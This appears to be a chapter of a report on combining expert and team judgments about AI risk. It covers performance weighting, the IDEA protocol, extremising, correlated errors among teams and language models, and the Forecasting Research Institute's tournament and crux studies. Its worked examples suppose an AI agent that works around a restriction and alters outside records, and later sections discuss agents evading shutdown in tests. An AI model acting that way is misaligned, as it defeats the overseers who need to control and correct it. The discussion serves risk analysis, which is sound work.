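*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compiles results from 49 panels held since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level, meaning a calibrated expert would score that badly less than one time in 20. Equal weighting therefore gives most of the weight to people whose stated uncertainty is unreliable.

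The early evidence for performance weights was weaker than it looked. They beat equal weights in 44 of 45 older panels, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison reused the formula and questions that had set the weights.

Colson and Cooke addressed the second problem with cross-validation. They set the weights using 80% of a panel's test questions, compared the two pools on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. The last column below shows the ratio of the performance-weighted pool's combined score to the equal-weighted pool's, averaged over the panels as a geometric mean.

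| Panels | Performance weights better | Equal weights better | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 panels, 2006 to March 2015 | 26 | 7 | 1.44 |
| 49 panels since 2006, including those 33 | 42 | 7 | 1.63 |

When Colson and Cooke added 40 older panels and averaged over splits of all sizes, performance weights won in 54 of 73 panels and equal weights in 19. Testing the weights on held-back questions shrinks the advantage considerably. In the 33 newer panels, the ratio of the performance-weight score to the equal-weight score was 3.36 when the same questions set the weights and tested them. The ratio also varies a lot between panels. It was above 7 in one and below 0.5 in another.

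On held-back questions, the average gain from performance weighting comes entirely from narrower distributions. The performance-weighted pool was much more informative than the equal-weighted pool but slightly less well calibrated. Cooke and colleagues report mean calibration scores of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weighting is therefore a good choice for someone who wants a usable estimate, but less so for someone who wants to know how bad an AI incident could get, because a range that is too narrow could leave out the worst cases.

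Much depends on whether a panel contains a good expert. The ratio was 2.1 in panels whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.5 and 1.2 in the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses Cooke's weights to combine language models' answers. It similarly reports that simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and that the weights helped most when some were unreliable.

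### Objections and replies

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to test the weights on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this to 28 panels and found a significant advantage, but a second analysis, of 40 panels, found none.

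Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the results are half heads and half tails. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weights, and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining results favour the first expert, who now gets four times the weight of the second. The pooled probability for the missing tail is then only 32%. Removing a head instead gives that head a probability of 32% too. This bias makes the mixed early results weaker evidence against performance weights than they seem.

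Critics also wanted the pools compared on a measure other than Cooke's own score. One study of 62 panels, which Colson and Cooke cite, checked which pool's median was closer to the truth. The performance-weighted pool was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same questions in many different splits, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be, but the result does not depend on the formula that set the weights.

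A deeper objection is that experts may not differ in any lasting way. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same main title, objected that Bolger and Rowe had not used the public data on how experts perform.

Cooke and colleagues later tested the objection. They shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels at random, so that each "expert" became a mixture of several people, and repeated this 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only luck, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in about 2 or 3 of the panels, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that experts really differ, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences might be luck in about a fifth of panels.

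Ten or so test questions may not be enough to identify the best expert, even when experts are known to differ. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight in some calculations and all of it in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights.

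Calleo's simulations suggest the cut-off is part of the problem. With eight experts and 20 test questions, weights without a cut-off reduced prediction error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the cut-off put almost all the weight on one or two experts, and most of the gain disappeared.

Calleo also objects that the calibration score treats test questions as independent, when their answers often have a common cause. Suppose every question asks how a newly released AI model will do on a different test, and the model is much better than anyone expected. All the answers will then be surprising, and even a calibrated expert will look overconfident. In three studies on political violence, terrorism and oil, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 test questions contained as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each additional similar question adds less information, and if every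 pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more than about 15 independent ones would. An analyst testing AI teams should therefore ask about several systems and kinds of failure.

### The IDEA protocol

A different way to improve judgments is to change how analysts ask for them. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe a protocol called IDEA:

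- *Investigate*: each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate.
- *Discuss*: the experts see one another's estimates and discuss their reasons with a facilitator, who also clears up differences in what they take the question to mean.
- *Estimate*: each expert gives a second estimate anonymously, with no need to agree with the others.
- *Aggregate*: the analyst combines the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

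Ecologists use IDEA widely, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI-enabled cyberattacks. For numerical quantities, IDEA facilitators often ask experts for four things in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the interval contains the truth. Experts thus choose their own level of confidence instead of having to produce an interval for a fixed level such as 90%.

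*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested this with specialists in public health and ecology. Across three studies with 79 participants, 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. That is still overconfident, but Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call it a substantial improvement on earlier research. In the two studies that compared formats, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations more than a three-point question did (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18). The four-step question probably reduces overconfidence, but its true benefit over the three-point question could be tiny.

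The evidence on discussion comes from a forecasting tournament in which 150 people used the IDEA protocol to answer 155 questions about world events. After discussion, most people's forecasts became more accurate and their intervals narrower. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice. People who posted more comments and sources were also more accurate, perhaps because conscientious people post more and forecast more carefully.

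The last step also matters, because IDEA analysts have often averaged the experts' figures instead of their distributions. Suppose one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely, while averaging the distributions gives a range that covers both views. In a US study of food poisoning, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their middle figures was 533, but the middle of their averaged distributions was close to the correct number, 200.

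Hemming and colleagues compared the options using IDEA estimates from eight groups for 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's 90% intervals contained 77% of the true answers with averaged figures and 85% with averaged distributions. Cooke's weights made the distributions narrower but not better calibrated. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve IDEA's results but are not guaranteed to.

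### Extremising

Extremising adjusts for the teams' separate evidence by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. The right value of *a* depends on how much of the evidence is separate.

Suppose five teams start from even odds and each concludes there is a 70% chance that an AI agent will work around a certain restriction. If their evidence is independent, *a* should be 5, which gives odds of (7/3)⁵, or a probability of about 99%. If they all read the same test report, *a* should be 1 and the answer is still 70%. Members of an IDEA group discuss their evidence before making their final estimates, so there is less reason to extremise those estimates.

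Extremising also makes overconfidence worse. Suppose the teams give a probability of 90%, but their 90% claims have been right only 70% of the time. Extremising with *a* = 1.5 would raise the pooled probability to 96%, when the user should lower it.

For rare harms, pushing estimates away from 50% can reverse what the evidence shows. Suppose several teams start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises its estimate to 3%. Extremising with *a* = 1.5 gives 0.5%, which is below the base rate. Extremising the change from the base rate instead gives 5.1%. Organisers of forecasting tournaments can choose *a* by checking hundreds of past questions, but nobody has such a record for catastrophic AI harm.

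### The cost of taking a team at its word

In the earlier case of the agent that altered outside records, the company's confidence was 0.5 in Team A, 0.6 in Team B and 0.3 in Team C. Suppose Team A says it is 90% sure of its explanation, and the company replaces 0.5 with 0.9 in the weighting rule, keeping the other assumptions the same.

| Confidence in Team A | Persistence has a role | Retraining alone works | Rewriting the instructions alone works | Repairing the monitor alone works |
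|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 20% | 51% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 28% | 31% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 36% | 10% | 62% |

The probability that trained persistence has a role is almost equal to the confidence that the company entered for Team A. The other two teams barely affect it. Team C's disagreement lowers it, but the rule discards the possibility that all three teams are wrong, which raises it by about the same amount. Although nobody has learned anything new about the agent, rewriting the instructions goes from the second-best remedy to the worst.

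A team's confidence is a poor guide to the probability the company should enter. In the IDEA tournament, Hanea and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also notes that more confident people are no more accurate on average, although a person's confidence in one judgment relative to another may be informative. The company would do better to look at Team A's record. If later experiments confirmed only half of the explanations that Team A was 90% sure of, the company should enter 0.5.

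### Testing a causal structure

A record of this kind is hard to build for catastrophic AI harm. Test questions can cover near-term facts, such as how often a monitor will fail or how well the next model will do on a hacking test. But no AI catastrophe has occurred that would let us check which team drew the right path from a model's release to mass harm. Murray and colleagues say that even for ordinary harm from AI, there is too little data to validate risk models easily. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk.

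Using test scores to weight causal models assumes that a team that is good at estimating near-term facts is also good at identifying causes. The existing evidence supports only the narrower claim that people who estimate well tend to keep doing so on the same kind of question. Hanea and colleagues put the best forecasters from one year into a group of their own the next year, and on the same kind of question that group was more accurate than the others, though not significantly so. Cooke's panels show that some experts are consistently better at estimating quantities in their field. But his classical model doesn't score causal graphs, so its results can't show whether those experts would also draw the right arrows.

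*Benchmark exercise on expert judgment techniques in PSA Level 2* (Cojazzi, Fogli and colleagues, 2001) describes a nuclear safety project that set out to compare five methods of using expert judgment, first for estimating numbers and then for developing accident scenarios. The project completed the first phase but carried out the second only at a preliminary level. It remains unknown whether people who answer test questions accurately also judge causal structure well.

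Analysts can narrow the gap by writing test questions about interventions. Before Team C ran its experiment, the company could have asked all three teams how often an agent trained without the reward for persistence would still work around the restriction. Team A's model predicts far fewer workarounds and Team C's predicts no change, so the result would have tested a causal link as well as the teams' numerical estimates. The same approach could check other early steps, such as whether a filter stops an agent from giving dangerous instructions. It cannot test later steps, such as whether an attacker would go on to cause mass casualties, and a high score on the early steps is only a weak reason to trust a team's estimates for the later ones.

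## Shared errors: when several teams count as fewer

A team's answers to test questions show how far to trust that team, but not whether other teams make the same mistakes. Jackson and colleagues argue that when risk models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in those estimates should rise. This is true only if the teams would probably have disagreed if they were wrong. When two teams blame the same cause for an incident, their agreement is strong evidence if they worked separately and had many wrong causes to choose from. But if one team copied the other, the second report adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether or not the cause was real.

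### The effective number of teams

Most teams fall somewhere between these extremes, and a short calculation shows how much each extra team is worth. Suppose *n* teams estimate the same quantity. Each team's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two teams have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The first term in the square brackets comes from the teams' own errors, and the second from the errors they share. An average of *m* independent teams would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of teams:

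m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten teams and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation adding teams never gives the equivalent of more than two independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 3 teams count as | 10 teams count as | Any number of teams counts as less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
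| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The analysis goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low.

The effective number of teams can also serve as the exponent for extremising, if the teams' evidence is roughly normally distributed. The five teams that each reported a 70% chance of a workaround count as 1.7 teams if the correlation is 0.5. Their pooled answer is then about 80%, compared with 70% if their evidence were fully shared and 99% if it were independent.

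In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the teams' errors, not their answers. Two excellent teams will often agree because both are right, so ρ must be estimated from questions with known answers, not from how often the teams agree.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of whether people who work separately make different errors comes from software. Engineers sometimes commission several programs for the same job, run them side by side and use the output that most of them produce. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

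Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California. Each student wrote a program to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any reference books. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

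Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

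Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made the same mistakes on them. For instance, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts. Copying between classmates would not explain the common faults, because they involved programs from both universities. Teams analysing an AI system could likewise all miss the same obscure pathway to harm without speaking to each other.

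Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that it had no proper development process, too little testing and a problem too small to allow real variety, and that their own experiments had come out differently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson's specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, whereas the critics' 64-page specification dictated many algorithms, leaving less room for variety.

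Knight and Leveson's best reply to their critics is that other researchers repeated the result. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. The researchers, who included Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. All these programs were small, and students wrote the ones in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

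Using several programs still helped a great deal. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. Consulting several hazard teams can therefore be well worthwhile even when their errors overlap, but treating those errors as independent would overstate the benefit.

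### Language models that share wrong answers

Researchers can measure shared error much more precisely for large language models, because they can test each model on thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%.

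In the larger set, with other listed features held equal, pairs of models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A user who relied on company names would have counted these models as two opinions, and neither company had publicly stated any connection between them.

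Comparing with random choice exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. But when counting votes, it doesn't matter whether shared errors come from common ancestry or a misleading question.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.2 independent models. With that correlation, no number of models could count as more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent models with the same accuracy.

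Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Pairs of models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.9. Weighting the models by their accuracy barely improved the results, so performance weights cannot make up for a lack of independence.

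Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so on ambiguous sentences, answers that reflected another reasonable reading may have been marked wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7.

Forecasts by language models look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At the average of 0.77, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, at which three people would count as 1.9 to 2.5. The figures for the models probably overstate the problem, because forecast errors include surprises nobody could have predicted. Even if two forecasters were perfect and gave identical probabilities,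 their errors would have a correlation of 1.

An average correlation can also hide the cases that matter most. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that every model got wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted far fewer such questions. The equivalent in hazard analysis would be a pathway to harm that every team misses, and a low average correlation on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that at least one team would notice it.

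### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer. Research centres borrow code from one another for simulating the atmosphere, oceans and land surface, so an international comparison of climate models may include several that are closely related. In the early 2010s, Reto Knutti and colleagues drew a family tree of these models based on similarities in their simulated temperature and rainfall. Models from the same centre, or with shared code, tended to be on neighbouring branches.

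One remedy is to weight each model by how well it reproduces past observations, then divide that weight by 1 plus the sum of the model's similarities to the others. Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones. Two identical models that resemble no others each get half the weight they would otherwise have, so together they count as one.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so it's hard to say how much this weighting improves predictions. Researchers instead treat one model's simulated future as real and try to predict it from the other models. In these tests, weighting models by both accuracy and similarity has generally improved predictions. But the tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from giving similar models less weight, and they can't detect an error that all the models share, including the one treated as real.

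Jackson and colleagues cite a related success in weather forecasting, where weighted combinations of models gave well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of models. The weights reflect each model's predictive skill, which weather forecasters can check every day but analysts of catastrophic AI harm cannot.

Applying the climate method to causal models could also discount agreement that a user should trust. Two teams that discovered the same real cause from separate evidence would have similar models, and the method would treat that similarity as a sign that the models share a source. To tell copies from independent discoveries, the user needs to know where each team got its evidence.

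### A copied team in the three-team example

With confidences of 0.5 in Team A, 0.6 in Team B and 0.3 in Team C, the weighting rule from Alrajeh and colleagues gave a 49% probability that trained persistence had a role in the agent's workaround.

Suppose a fourth team, A2, also blames trained persistence. Its members inherited Team A's model and ran no tests of their own. The company doesn't know this, so it enters a confidence of 0.5 for Team A2 as well.

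Under the rule, the chance that at least one of Teams A and A2 is right is now 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75. Both conflict with Team C, so persistence has a role only if Team C is wrong, which gives 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. If Teams A and A2 are both wrong, at least one of Teams B and C must be right, which gives 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18. These two cases sum to 0.705, so the probability that persistence has a role is 0.525/0.705, or 74%, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

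| How the company treats Team A2 | Persistence has a role | Retraining alone works | Rewriting the instructions alone works | Repairing the monitor alone works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a copy of Team A | 49% | 20% | 51% | 72% |
| As partly dependent (correlation 0.5) | 62% | 25% | 38% | 69% |
| As independent | 74% | 30% | 26% | 66% |

In the middle row, the correlation is between Team A being right and Team A2 being right. That might be reasonable if Team A2 had started from Team A's model but repeated some of its tests. Counting a pure copy as independent makes retraining look better than rewriting the instructions, even though the evidence still favours rewriting by a wide margin. The company should instead enter one confidence for the two teams together.

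### How AI evaluators could come to share errors

Teams that evaluate AI systems can become dependent in several ways. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others:

- **The same benchmarks.** Jackson and colleagues describe a set of published models of AI-enabled cyberattacks that relies mainly on two common hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A flaw in either could mislead every team that uses it. There is no published estimate of how much shared error this causes.
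- **The same access.** A developer may give every outside team the same version of a system, the same logs and the same explanations. If the logs leave something out, all the teams may miss it. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence on how often it happens.
- **The same literature.** In the industrial exercises, a shared failure rate led three ASSURANCE teams to the same estimate, but two hydrogen teams that cited the same report still disagreed widely. There is no equivalent study of AI evaluators.
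- **The same people.** There is no evidence on whether staff who move between evaluation bodies take their errors with them. The field is certainly small. The paper by Jackson and colleagues compares two leading approaches to AI risk modelling, and its authors include people who developed each of them.
- **The same AI tools.** Here the evidence is strongest, because teams that use language models to search for hazards or grade test results may inherit the models' shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, since it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Two teams with different AI judges could therefore overrate the same system. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models stand in for human experts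 on AI risk.

### Remedies

Teams can most easily avoid copying by drafting their causal model before they see anyone else's. The IDEA protocol uses this approach for numerical estimates, but nobody appears to have tested the approach on causal graphs. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately throughout, and their programs still failed on the same cases. Separate drafts therefore prevent teams from copying one another's mistakes, but not from making the same mistake on their own. They also preserve each team's original view, so a user can see which teams changed their minds after a discussion.

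Recording sources lets the user count teams correctly, though it doesn't make them more independent. The company in the example needed to know only that Team A2 had inherited its model. For each arrow and each important number, a team could state whether it came from the team's own test, a developer's report, a published paper, another team or an AI tool. Such records matter more for human teams because their correlation is hard to measure. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after about 200 questions, while expert panels typically answer about ten.

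Of these remedies, only deliberately varying the teams' methods is aimed at errors that teams would make even when working separately. The variety has to affect how the teams reason. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, so a misunderstanding could pass into all three. Hiring evaluators who use AI tools from three developers may be similarly superficial variety.

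Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer some evidence that models with deeper differences share fewer errors. They compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' texts, after allowing for which characters the texts contained. Pairs with fewer common patterns also shared fewer errors on separate tests, and this held on all ten benchmarks after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.17 and the most different pairs still averaged 0.09. The study compared existing models, so it does not show that making a model or a team work differently would reduce its shared errors.

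For hazard analysis, one team could work backwards from the harm with a fault tree, another could go through the system component by component, and a third could experiment on the agent itself. Some of these teams may be less accurate than the best available but still be worth including. Suppose two teams are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, so together they count as 1.1 independent teams. Adding a third team of the same kind raises this to only 1.15. Adding an independent team whose errors have twice the variance raises it to 1.6, if the user gives that team a suitably lower weight.

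## Studies of why AI forecasters disagree

People's estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Nobody can yet check these estimates, but researchers can ask people with opposing views to identify where their reasoning diverges. The Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how people predict the future, has run several such studies.

### The persuasion tournament

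From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimating risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many topics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, participants competed in teams for money, and the organisers hoped the experts and superforecasters would converge.

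AI experts and superforecasters did not converge on AI risk. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither group persuaded the other much. The groups were often closer on near-term developments. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

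Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute designed its next study partly to test this.

### Checking the near-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI, as *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows for three tests of language models:

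| Test | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave to it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On each of the three tests, the experts assigned the actual result 2.2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all three results probably occurred because language models improved faster than people expected, so together they may be little stronger evidence than a single result.

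The results also cover only what AI can do, not the harm it causes. A superforecaster could accept that progress was faster than expected and still doubt that capable AI would kill everyone. The check is a reason to give the experts more weight on the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk.

### Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants

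In April and May 2023, the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, suggested many of these concerned participants.

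The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a call with a concerned participant in which they summarised each other's views. The sceptics also did background reading and questioned outside AI risk experts.

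The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even at the end, the highest sceptical estimate (2%) was below the lowest concerned one (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, so the debate produced even less convergence than the change in medians.

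Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched the other group's own. This is good evidence that participants could recognise the opposing arguments, although people can summarise an argument without fully considering it. Keeping one's view after engaging with opponents is also common outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

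### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the central question. Most were about whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these questions and about an hour on each of four.

For each possible event C, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe, U, if it did. The organisers worked out the probability of catastrophe if C did not happen. They then calculated the question's *value of information*, or how much a person should expect to learn about U from the answer:

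- Value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))
- D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures the size of a change from probability q to probability p. Dividing the result by the value of being told whether U happens gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the question would remove. An event that would completely change a person's mind still scores low if that person thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

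Suppose a concerned team puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptical team puts it at 1%. They consider two invented events:

| Event by 2030 | Team | Chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents evade shutdown in tests | Concerned | 40% | 29% | 14% | 3.3% |
| AI agents evade shutdown in tests | Sceptical | 5% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 17% |
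| Leading safety researchers become much less worried | Concerned | 20% | 4% | 24% | 5.2% |
| Leading safety researchers become much less worried | Sceptical | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The concerned team would learn most from the researchers' views, and the sceptical team would learn most from the shutdown tests. The analyst checks whether an answer would bring the teams together by comparing the current gap of 19 percentage points with the expected gap once the answer is known. This requires a single probability for the event, so Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two sides' odds. For the shutdown tests, this gives a probability of about 16% that agents evade shutdown. The gap would be 18.5 points if they did and 13.5 if they did not, so the expected gap is 14.3 points.

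For the researchers' views, the expected gap is still 19 points. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later. If both teams give an event the same probability, they cannot expect its outcome to narrow the gap in percentage points. For the same reason, one sceptic in the study decided to raise their estimate tenfold straight away, because they thought there was about a 50% chance they would change it within seven years, almost certainly upwards.

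### How much the best cruxes explained

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would have narrowed their disagreement more by learning the answer to this question than by learning the answer to any other question due to resolve by 2030.

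Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. The sceptic gives a 15% chance that METR will find these abilities and the concerned participant gives 31.5%, which pools to about 22%. The gap between them would grow to about 30 points if METR found the abilities and shrink to 19 if it did not. The researchers report that learning the answer would close 5.35% of the gap, from 22.7 points to 21.48, but that percentage is the reduction on their logarithmic measure of disagreement. Calculated in percentage points from the pair's forecasts, the expected gap is about 21.7, a reduction of 4.6%.

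Even this small reduction depends on the pooling rule. If the concerned participant is right that the chance of such a finding is 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If the sceptic is right that it is 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned participant becoming less worried when nothing alarming happens.

The scores could be low even if the participants chose good questions, because someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The participants also scored each question separately, so the study cannot show how much several surprising answers together would change their forecasts.

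The two groups' top cruxes did not overlap, apart from the views of people they trusted. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics would learn more from new lethal technologies or an AI visibly seeking power. If several prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would stay the same.

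Members of the same group also disagreed about what an event would mean. When asked about a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070, ten of the 22 participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was near. Both views were common among the concerned participants, so a single "concerned" model would hide their disagreement about whether such growth makes catastrophe more or less likely.

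### Deeper differences

The groups agreed more about the long term. Each gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also estimated when, if ever, AI would first cause one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The table shows each group's median answers, which need not add up to 100%.

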